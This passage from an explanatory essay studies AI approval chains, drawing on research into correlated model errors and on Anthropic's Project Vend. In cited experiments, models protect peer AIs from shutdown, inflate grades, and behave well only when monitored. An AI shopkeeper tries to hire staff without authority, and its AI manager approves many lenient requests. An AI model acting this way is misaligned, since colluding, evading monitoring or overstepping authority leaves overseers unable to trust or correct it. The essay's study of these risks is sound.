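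The defenders make a good case for using the manufacturer's engineers, but a weaker one for letting the manufacturer choose and manage them. The older arrangement used the same expertise, and the engineers dealt more directly with the FAA. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new member of such a unit and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with the members' work.

The FAA also took back the job of signing off each finished 737 MAX before delivery. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing, and the two now alternate weeks. If both kept records of the faults they found, the FAA could compare how thoroughly each checks very similar aircraft.

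## What if the approvers share the same training?

Three approvers who each pass 30% of bad requests will together pass only 2.7% if their mistakes are independent. People's mistakes often aren't, as Bowen objected about the clearances in Oakland. Copies of an AI model have far more in common than most colleagues do, because they learned the same things from the same data. Suppose the insurance company replaces its three approvers with copies of one language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the first copy doesn't check whether the data team's existing machines are busy, the second and third probably won't either.

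### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose a fifth of bad requests fall into a blind spot that every copy has, so all the copies pass them. A model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so the copies can still disagree about the other bad requests, and each copy independently passes 12.5% of those. A single copy then passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%, of all bad requests, the same as each approver in the earlier example. But *n* copies in a row pass:

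0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ

| Approvers | Bad requests passed if mistakes are independent | Bad requests passed by copies with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

Adding a second copy of the approver is useful, but a third stops only about one more bad request in a hundred. At least 20% of bad requests get through no matter how many copies are added.

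In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses the same formula for questions that every model in a group gets wrong, and proves that comparing models two at a time can't show how often they all fail together. In the example, any two copies both pass 21.25% of bad requests. Three approvers with the same miss rates and the same overlap between each pair could jointly pass anywhere from 12.5% to 21.25%. To find the actual rate, the company would have to give all three the same test requests and count the bad ones that all three pass.

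Adding copies of the same approver catches fewer bad requests than adding independent approvers, but it also blocks fewer good ones. Three independent approvers who each pass 90% of good requests pass only 73% of them together. If three copies all wrongly refuse the same 10%, the other 90% still get through.

The blind spot matters more if the requester uses the same model as the approver. Suppose the data team has a copy of the model check its drafts and, in good faith, drops every request the copy objects to. Out of 100 bad drafts, the team drops 70 and sends 30, of which 20 are in the blind spot. If the approver is another copy, it passes those 20 and about one of the other ten, so it misses 71% of the bad requests it receives. An independent approver with a miss rate of 0.3 would pass only nine of the 30. Companies could easily end up with this arrangement. In Project Vend, Anthropic's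 experiment with an AI-run shop, one version of Claude managed another.

The figure of one fifth is invented, so the next thing to establish is how much real models' mistakes overlap.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using three datasets, two of them from public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

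Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who misunderstood a question might often choose the same one too.

When two models both got a question wrong in the Hugging Face data, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same answer if they had the same developer, and about 8 points more likely if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

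The third dataset is closer to an approver's job. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. For models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with each other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But the result suggests that when one AI approver refuses a request, a second is less likely to give a different answer than if the two decided independently. This helps the company when the refusal was right,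 but makes a wrong refusal harder to correct.

Deciding whether a team needs $400,000 of computing also involves forecasting demand. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites earlier research giving a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the correlation depends partly on the questions: when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

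Rough numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. If the data team, the department head and the director each ask an AI model how fast demand will grow, agreement among the three answers should reassure them much less than agreement among three independent experts. In financial trading, models that never communicate also tend to produce the same signals, according to *Unanimously Bullish* (2026).

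### Do models favour models like themselves?

An AI approver might also be too lenient with requests from a similar model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, although the relationship was weaker for most of the larger judges.

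In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's answers. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

This can happen without anything like loyalty. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct whoever gives it, and a similar model is more likely to give that answer. Hiding the requester's identity from the approver therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found the same effect, and also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. An AI approver might therefore refuse a good request because the requester has information that the approver lacks.

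Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Their study links similarity to generous judging but can't prove that one causes the other, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing two "decision models" with three language models on essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded. The decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and give a confidence score but write no text.

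The language models gave the same wrong answer as the decision model Jev in 96% of cases across 84 of Jev's most confident errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so in about 50% of cases. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Some of these errors are debatable. Among items graded by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the graders disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the graders followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they call this exploratory. The insurance company may well have similar conventions. If everyone in finance knows that a team should use its idle weekend capacity before renting more, but this isn't in any policy, three AI approvers reading the policy will all miss the problem. The company could fix that by writing the rule down, without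 changing any of the models.

The same study tested an arrangement much like an approval limit, in which a decision model made the judgements it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. This often saved more than half the cost of using the best language model alone. But it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight. Jev's shared errors were most common among its most confident judgements, which it would not pass to the language model.

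### How much does this tell us about spending requests?

None of these studies used spending requests. The closest task may be reviewing a long document whose author wants it approved. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two models to review them. The errors included figures in the abstract that contradicted the results, and conclusions that were the opposite of what the evidence showed. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the instructions included a sentence on cross-checking the paper's claims.

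The two models missed somewhat different errors. Given only the text, Pixtral found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. But under the ordinary instructions, neither found any case where someone had reversed the direction of a trend. For the company, that would be like two approvers both accepting "usage is rising" above a table that shows it falling.

The models also scored papers higher than the human reviewers did. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. With only the text, the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. An approver that scored requests this way would add another approval but very little information.

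Telling the models that the authors came from prestigious or obscure institutions changed neither the scores they gave nor the number of errors they found. This may be an advantage over human reviewers, who tend to favour prestigious authors, though Alharbi notes that earlier tests of AI reviewers found the same bias. The experiment didn't test whether a model is more lenient when it knows that another AI wrote the document. No human reviewers looked for the planted errors, so the experiment can't show that people would have found more. Both models tested are well behind the best current ones.

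Quiz results could overstate or understate the overlap in spending decisions. A quiz mostly tests what a model learned in training, while a spending request depends on facts about one company. Two models with different training will both miss the idle machines if the request omits them, but even a copy of the requester's model might notice them if the request lists them in a table.

Whether models fail on the same questions also depends on the form of the question. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions twice. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right. When the models had to write their own answers, every model got the same 12.7% of the questions wrong. All the models also failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems and 7.9% of a set of programming problems. Noticing that something is missing from a request is closer to writing an answer than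 to choosing one, even though approving the request looks like a multiple-choice question with two options.

Independence also matters less as the approvers improve. If a model missed only 2% of bad requests, three copies with identical mistakes would pass 2% of them, still less than the 2.7% that would get past three independent approvers who each miss 30%. A company could therefore gain from replacing human approvers with copies of a very good model. However, the same 2% would get through every time, and a requester could learn to exploit that.

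### Do different prompts or roles help?

The easiest way to vary the approvers is to give copies of a model different instructions, such as telling one to act as a sceptical auditor. This doesn't seem to make them much more independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel of *k* models was worth from the average correlation *φ* between their errors:

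*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and making the answers more random gave between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the figure to 1.94. Kohli estimated that a panel of human labellers was worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three versions of the task, so the human labellers weren't fully independent either.

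Software provides similar evidence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, using three prompting strategies and five programming languages. They combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompt or the language.

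Instructions can still make each approver better. The cross-checking instruction in Alharbi's experiment nearly doubled the number of errors found, though it may not have made the two models' mistakes less alike. A company that wants fewer bad approvals should care about both how many errors each approver catches and how often the approvers miss the same ones.

### Does different information help?

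Giving the approvers different information looks more promising. Suppose half of the blind spot in the original example exists because requests leave out facts about existing equipment. If the third copy reads the machines' usage logs as well as the request, and recognises what they show, the blind spot shrinks from 20% of bad requests to 10%. The copy doesn't need different training for this. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) could not create variety among small models by prompting them with different personas. It suggests that giving them different tools or information might work, but does not test this.

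But more information doesn't always help. When Alharbi gave the models the papers' figures as well as the text, the models found fewer errors and gave higher scores. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never seen. An approver with access to the usage logs may not read them properly, so the company would need to plant requests that the logs contradict and check whether the approver catches them.

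### Do different developers help?

Using a different model helps more than rewording the instructions, but models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 models on true and false claims. This table shows its results alongside similar correlations from other studies. The measurements come from different tasks, so the useful comparison is across each row.

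| Source | Copies of one model | Different models from one family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.80 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Kohli | not measured | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | not measured | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* | 0.91 | no clear difference | 0.59 |

Most of the gain comes from not using a copy. Going further and choosing another developer's model adds surprisingly little.

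Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that converts these correlations into missed requests. If two approvers both have a miss rate *p*, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the share of bad requests that both pass is:

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a miss rate of 0.3, two independent approvers pass 9% of bad requests. Two copies with a correlation of 0.80 pass about 26%. Two different models with a correlation of 0.42, which Chen measured in a mixed group of similar quality, pass about 18%. Replacing one copy with a different model therefore stops nearly half of the extra bad requests that pass because the approvers aren't independent. Keeping the copies and reducing their miss rate from 0.3 to 0.2 would work about as well, with 17% of bad requests passing.

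Gorbett and colleagues found the same trade-off by reading models' internal activity. With one of their two methods, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With the other method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related.

Choosing varied models may not add much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most diverse groups of five models with equally capable groups. After a correction for chance agreement, the diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the margin of error included no difference.

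### Voting and vetoes

A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen also found that a vote among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three. But when the models were of similar quality, a mixed group of three beat three runs of the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

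Any one approver in a chain can refuse a request, so a bad request gets through only if every approver is wrong. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Kohli's nine models were each wrong on about 32% of items, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. If the items had been bad requests, nine vetoes would have stopped most of them, despite the correlated errors. But all nine models were right on only 29% of items, so if the items had been good requests and one wrong answer was enough to refuse them, the vetoes would have blocked most of those too. A long chain of different AI approvers could easily stop most bad requests but refuse too many good ones to be useful.

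A mixed group can also work well when its members are already reliable. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents had written to the same specification, each on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would have been expected if their failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all possible trios never failed.

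Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the program separately. Their programs also failed together much more often than chance predicted. In the new experiment, many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A spending policy that allows "reasonable growth" without defining it could likewise make the three approvers fail together, whether they are copies of one model, models from three developers, or people.

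## What incentives does an AI approver have?

Suppose two AI approvers sign the data team's $400,000 request. The first never noticed that half of the team's machines sit idle at weekends. The second mentioned this in its reasoning but approved the request anyway. The company overspends by $150,000 in both cases, but the remedies differ. Usage logs might have stopped the first approver, but the second already knew about the idle machines. Copies of one model can share a tendency to approve requests, just as they can share a blind spot.

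If the requester and the approver both want to spend exactly what the board would, the chain works perfectly. Their shared preferences cause problems when those preferences differ from the board's.

### Should a principal pick someone who agrees with her?

*Delegating to Enemies*, by Gersen and Vermeule (2012), describes the ally principle, which says that, all else equal, a principal will delegate more authority to agents who share her preferences. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, credits Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, and others with showing that the principle requires agents to be fully informed and equally able. When ability differs, a loyal approver who can't understand a usage table may be worse than a less loyal one who can.

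Jo shows that the rule can fail even then if the principal delegates to a hierarchy. In the model, a subordinate makes a choice, and the boss either accepts it or replaces it with her own at some loss to herself. In the insurance company, the data team would name a figure, and the director would sign it or substitute another. Overruling the team takes time and causes friction, so suppose she does it only when the request is more than $100,000 from her preferred figure. The team wants $400,000 and the board wants $250,000.

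| What the director would choose | What the team asks for and gets | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| $320,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| $250,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| $150,000 | $250,000 | $0 |

The team asks for the most the director will tolerate, up to the amount it wants. If she would choose $320,000, she is slightly closer to the board than to the team, but the team still gets everything it wants. A director who wants exactly what the board wants still approves $100,000 of padding. The board does best with a director who would spend less than it wants, because her reluctance to overrule people offsets her stinginess. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, a later article with the same argument, concludes that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the ally principle.

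Appointing a stingy approver can backfire if she doesn't read every request. In one of Jo's variants, the boss only sometimes notices what the subordinate chose. If the $150,000 director reads half of the requests, the team does better by asking for the full $400,000 and hoping she doesn't read it. The average loss is then $125,000, which is more than with a director who shares the board's aims.

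In another variant, overruling a request becomes harder for the director the further she moves the figure, and her preferences no longer affect the outcome. Suppose she always cuts a request halfway towards the $250,000 she would choose. A team that wants $400,000 can get it by asking for $550,000. This works only if the team can predict how she cuts. A requester that runs the same model as the approver could learn this by testing different figures on its own copy.

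The evidence on real legislatures is mixed. In one study Jo cites, Congress delegated less when the other party held the presidency. In another, of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996, divided government made no difference. These studies test the principle only indirectly, because researchers can't measure an agency's preferences well.

### Collusion with a payment

A supervisor can also side with the people he supervises because they pay him. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, usually cited in its 1986 version) gives the standard model of this. In its example, a worker makes parts, some faulty, and the company sees only that the parts arrived. A supervisor tests a sample and reports how many were faulty, but he can hide faults.

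If secret payments are impossible, the company can learn everything the supervisor knows by paying him only a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie. It can then pay the worker less when the supervisor's report is bad.

If the worker loses $500 whenever the supervisor reports a fault, the worker can offer the supervisor $200 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off. The company could try paying the supervisor $600 for each fault he reports, but then the two would together gain $100 from every faulty part, and the worker would have a reason to make faulty parts. In Tirole's example, the supervisor becomes useless, so the company shouldn't hire one.

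Tirole calls this an extreme case, because the company observes nothing else about quality. If it could count customers' returns, it could base the supervisor's pay on them.

Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours instead of money. His evidence that supervisors and workers form coalitions comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, where foremen usually sided with their workers and superiors struggled to learn what was happening. Long relationships help people enforce such bargains, which he thinks helps explain why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants around. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bargain in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. In an approval chain, the equivalent would be a requester paying an approver to sign requests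 without reading them.

### Collusion without one

An AI approver has no obvious use for $200. But Tirole's fixed wage works only because the supervisor doesn't care whether the worker loses the $500. If he counts even 5% of that loss as his own, hiding a fault is worth $25 to him, and he will do it without being paid. Two copies of a model that tends to favour requesters would likewise need no payment, agreement or contact with each other to hide faults, so an auditor looking for secret dealings would find none.

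This kind of collusion should be easier to prevent, though. An expected penalty of $30 would outweigh a $25 bias, but a worker who can pay bribes might offer almost $500. This assumes the company can penalise the supervisor, which is harder when the supervisor is a model.

Experiments suggest that models sometimes favour others without payment. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, included tests in which a model graded another AI's work that was bad enough for an honest grade to lead to that AI's shutdown. The graders inflated their marks, and did so more when the records described the other AI as a cooperative colleague.

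The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested were about as lenient towards the human. The original researchers had offered two possible explanations, quoted in Fortune (2026): a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". This result makes solidarity a less likely explanation. If the same leniency extends to spending approvals, an AI approver may be too generous to human requesters as well.

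The replication also gives some evidence that models can see a problem and go ahead anyway. Another model classified Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in cases where Kimi protected a peer against its instructions. In 99% of them, Kimi acknowledged the conflict and offered a justification. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but Kimi seems to have noticed the conflict in these cases.

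None of this involved spending requests. Refusing the data team extra computing would not shut anyone down, so the favouritism could be much weaker with less at stake.

### What replaces pay and promotion?

A department head knows that his decisions may affect his bonus and his next job. The closest equivalent for a language model is the reward it received in training, when its developer scored its outputs and adjusted it to make high-scoring ones more likely. That training is over by the time the insurance company uses the model, but it leaves the model with tendencies that the company did not choose and may not know about.

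An AI approver may be inclined to help whoever is asking, because developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which answers are more helpful. In an ordinary conversation, the person asking is usually the one the model should serve. In an approval chain, the request might come from a data team while the principal is the board. A model that treats the team as its customer might look for reasons to approve the request.

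Training models to be helpful could plausibly make them lenient approvers, but this remains a guess until someone tests it on spending requests. Developers also train models to refuse some requests and to follow instructions from the company that deploys them, so a clear instruction to protect the company's money might be enough to prevent this leniency.

Reward for finished tasks could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains an approver on simulated projects and gives it one point whenever a project succeeds. A project has a 90% chance of success with $250,000 of computing and a 92% chance with $400,000. The approver learns to grant the larger amount, because the extra $150,000 raises its average reward by 0.02 points and it loses no points for spending more. If the developer deducted 0.01 points for every $50,000 spent, the extra money would bring a deduction of 0.03 points, which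 is more than the gain, and the approver would learn to refuse it.

People also respond to badly chosen targets, as the audit of the Army's purchase cards suggested. The Army could change those targets, but a company that rents a model usually can't change how the developer trained it.

### Can anyone reward or punish a model?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that a group of AI agents has the same basic problem as an employer with employees. Each agent has its own instructions, documents and tools, so it knows things that its supervisor doesn't. The supervisor could learn all of it only by processing everything the agents processed, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. This gap in knowledge does no harm as long as the agents report truthfully, but agents whose goals differ from the supervisor's may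 do better by hiding information.

The part about information is convincing, since the data team's AI agent may have seen usage logs that the approver has not. The part about goals rests largely on simulated tests in which models faced a conflict between goals or a threat of replacement. An agent that approves purchases would not normally face such a threat, though training on finished tasks could give it a milder conflict between goals.

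Economists usually recommend changing what the agent earns. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a gold miner on a fixed wage doesn't work hard, and his employer can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find persuades him to work hard, which raises his chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. The employer can then expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

It is unclear what would serve as a model's bonus. Rauba and colleagues concede that a "contract" with a model is ill-defined, and suggest treating public release as the start of the contract. On this view, a model that hides its faults until release is like the seller of a bad used car, and one that withholds information afterwards is like an employee who shirks.

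Fearon's definition of accountability requires a principal who can reward or punish the agent. The insurance company can lower a model's approval limit or replace the model. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal's power to withdraw an agent's authority from the owner's power to shut the agent down. If a supplier runs the approver, the company has only the first power and may need the supplier's help to retrain the model.

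These measures work as punishments only if the prospect of them changes what the model does beforehand, and there is some evidence that it can. In one condition of one of the peer experiments, the researchers told models that they were being monitored and would be retrained or replaced if they disobeyed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graders marked accurately when they thought people were watching and leniently when they didn't. The experiment combined the threat with the monitoring, so it can't show which mattered. Many employees would behave the same way, but a threat that works only under observation won't help with approvals that nobody checks.

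An AI approver can therefore meet Fearon's second condition, at least formally. But retraining, unlike punishment, changes the agent directly and doesn't depend on the agent wanting to avoid it. If retraining is reliable, it may matter less whether a model responds to threats.

### Measuring loss against a mandate

Ferreira's paper, published in September 2026, also proposes a way to measure agency loss. The principal records a mandate, which sets out the agent's goals, the scope of its authority and the constraints on it. The loss is then:

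value of the best permitted action − value of the action the agent chose

An evaluator calculates both values from the mandate and the best available facts, whatever the agent believed at the time.

Suppose the approver's mandate is to fund enough computing to meet expected demand, up to $500,000, and the evaluator finds that $250,000 would have been enough. Approving $400,000 then produces a loss of $150,000, even though the amount is within the limit. Refusing the request also produces a loss. Approving $600,000 would exceed the approver's authority, and Ferreira scores such violations separately so that a lucky outcome can't cancel them out.

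Under this measure, an agent scores worse if it finishes the task but uses more resources than the mandate warrants. When several options would do the job adequately, Ferreira also wants agents to prefer the one that uses fewer resources and leaves less behind for others to deal with. An approver trained this way would have a reason to trim the data team's request.

Finding the right answer to compare with is difficult. A test designer can decide in advance that $250,000 is enough, but in a real company nobody may find out how much was enough. The board may also leave something out of the mandate by mistake, so an agent could score a loss of zero and still disappoint the board. The measure also assigns the same $150,000 loss to an approver that didn't notice the idle machines and one that noticed but ignored them. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence about how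 well the measure works in practice.

### Why might an AI approver check better?

An AI approver with imperfect incentives could still do a better job than an overworked manager with good ones. Some approvers at Veterans Affairs had only about two and a half minutes per purchase. A company could run an AI approver at any hour, for as long as each request needed. Rauba and colleagues agree that lack of time is much less of a problem for an AI supervisor than for a human one.

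One view is that models are limited mainly by how much text they can take in at once, and that they also tend to lose information in long texts. That could be a serious problem for a model supervising hundreds of agents, but probably not for one reading a twenty-page request. More time to reason doesn't always improve behaviour. In the peer experiments, extra reasoning time made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect a peer, and Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely.

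Cheap reading would nearly eliminate the volunteer's dilemma. In the earlier example with three approvers, cutting the cost of reading from $50 to $1 would reduce the chance that nobody reads a request from one in eight to about one in 2,800. The company could also set up the software to give the model every attachment, so that the model wouldn't decide which ones to open. But the models that Alharbi tested received whole papers and still missed most of the planted errors, which is reason to doubt that an AI approver would notice the important problems in a request even if it read everything.

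Refusing may also be easier for an AI approver than for a director who has to face the team the next day. Suppose an AI approver in Jo's model replaces any figure more than $10,000 away from its own. The team can then get only $260,000 if the AI shares the board's aims, compared with $350,000 from the human director, but still gets $400,000 if the AI shares the team's aims.

Unlike the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA, a model also has no job to lose by reporting bad news. Prestigious authors didn't sway Alharbi's models either. But the graders in the peer experiments were more lenient towards colleagues with a good record of cooperation. An approver that can see its past dealings with the data team might favour the team for similar reasons.

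The case for testing is better supported. The replication ran the same situation 50 times for each model and condition, changing only who the colleague was or how well they had cooperated. Nobody could do this with a director, who would remember the first request. A company could send its AI approver the same padded request under different names and see whether the answer changed. With 50 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but 5,000 runs would cut it to about 1.4. But the results would be misleading if the model recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

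Retraining, if it works, fixes every copy of the model at once. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3 after the first stage to 15.1 after the last. Copying a peer to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. This was general training, so training aimed at removing the behaviour might have worked better. A company that retrains a lenient approver should still check some approvals that the model has no reason to think anyone will see.

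## How have AI managers handled requests from other AI agents?

The best-documented AI manager (an AI agent that directs other AI agents or approves their requests) is Seymour Cash, an AI chief executive that helped to run a snack shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop, which sold food, drinks and novelties to the company's staff. Andon Labs, a startup that sets up businesses for AI agents to run, built it. In the first phase, Claudius, a modified version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran the shop alone, gave away too many discounts and free items, and lost money. In the second phase, Anthropic added Seymour Cash to manage Claudius.

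### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

Claudius and Seymour used the same underlying model. They talked in their own chat channel, where Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report its results. In one message, Seymour told Claudius that Seymour had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing could be sold at a margin below 50%. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a human still checked every purchase. Apparently, no one above Seymour reviewed requests for discounts and refunds.

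After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers. But it granted about eight times as many, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled the number of store credits.

A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount. In a shop where every item sells for $10 and a discount takes off $2, 100 discounts and 10 refunds give up $300. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives up $340. Apart from the 80% fall and the tripling, these figures are invented, and they leave out free items and store credits. But they show how a manager can cut discounts sharply without saving anything. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money "in spite of the CEO".

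The rule on margins may explain why discounts fell so much. Seymour could compare any proposed price with a fixed number, whereas deciding whether a customer deserves a refund means finding out what went wrong. In human hierarchies, too, numerical targets are passed down through several levels more reliably than instructions about how to work. Some of the extra refunds may also have been deserved. The business was expanding at the time, and more customers would lead to more refunds under any manager.

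Seymour approved eight requests for every one it refused, so it refused about 11% of them. We can't tell from this rate how well Seymour scrutinized the requests, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of them it would have refused itself. If only 11% were bad, Seymour could have made every decision correctly. If half were bad, Seymour approved at least 78% of the bad ones.

### Shared blind spots and helpfulness

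One of Anthropic's two explanations for Seymour's poor performance is that Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, because they were the same model. When an employee asked to lock in a price for a large amount of onions in January, Seymour looked up wholesale prices and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price turned out differently, one side would pay the other the difference. Neither Claudius nor Seymour noticed that a 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts. Another employee told them, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

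The second explanation, which Anthropic suspects accounts for many of the models' problems, is that training them to be helpful made them run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is the first evidence from something like a real approval chain that helpful models make lenient approvers, but it is weak because Anthropic only suspects the cause and didn't try a less helpful model.

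The blind-spot explanation has the same weakness, because nobody gave Claudius a boss built on a different model. Better instructions also fixed some of the problems without changing the model. For example, Claudius and Seymour sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts. So some of Seymour's failings may have come from vague instructions.

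Having a boss may have made Claudius more relaxed about its mistakes. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire people, it replied that the plan "would need CEO approval anyway". This is only one remark, but it is consistent with free-riding on a later approver.

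### Checklists worked better

Making Claudius follow procedures was one of the changes that helped most. In the first phase, it had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic also changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.

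These changes gave the requester better information before it asked for anything, while Seymour added a second opinion based on much the same information. At the insurance company, the equivalent would be a form that the data team can't submit until it has entered last month's usage figures. If the figures are right, that could help more than adding a second copy of the approver.

Another new AI agent, Clothius, also did better than Seymour, so adding an agent wasn't a problem in itself. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped, since Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks.

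All these comparisons are rough. Anthropic had no control group, such as a second shop with the same tools and no chief executive. It also moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the prompts, added tools and opened shops in New York and London. There was no clear boundary between the two phases, and staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Any of these changes could account for part of the 80% fall in discounts.

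### A forged board decision

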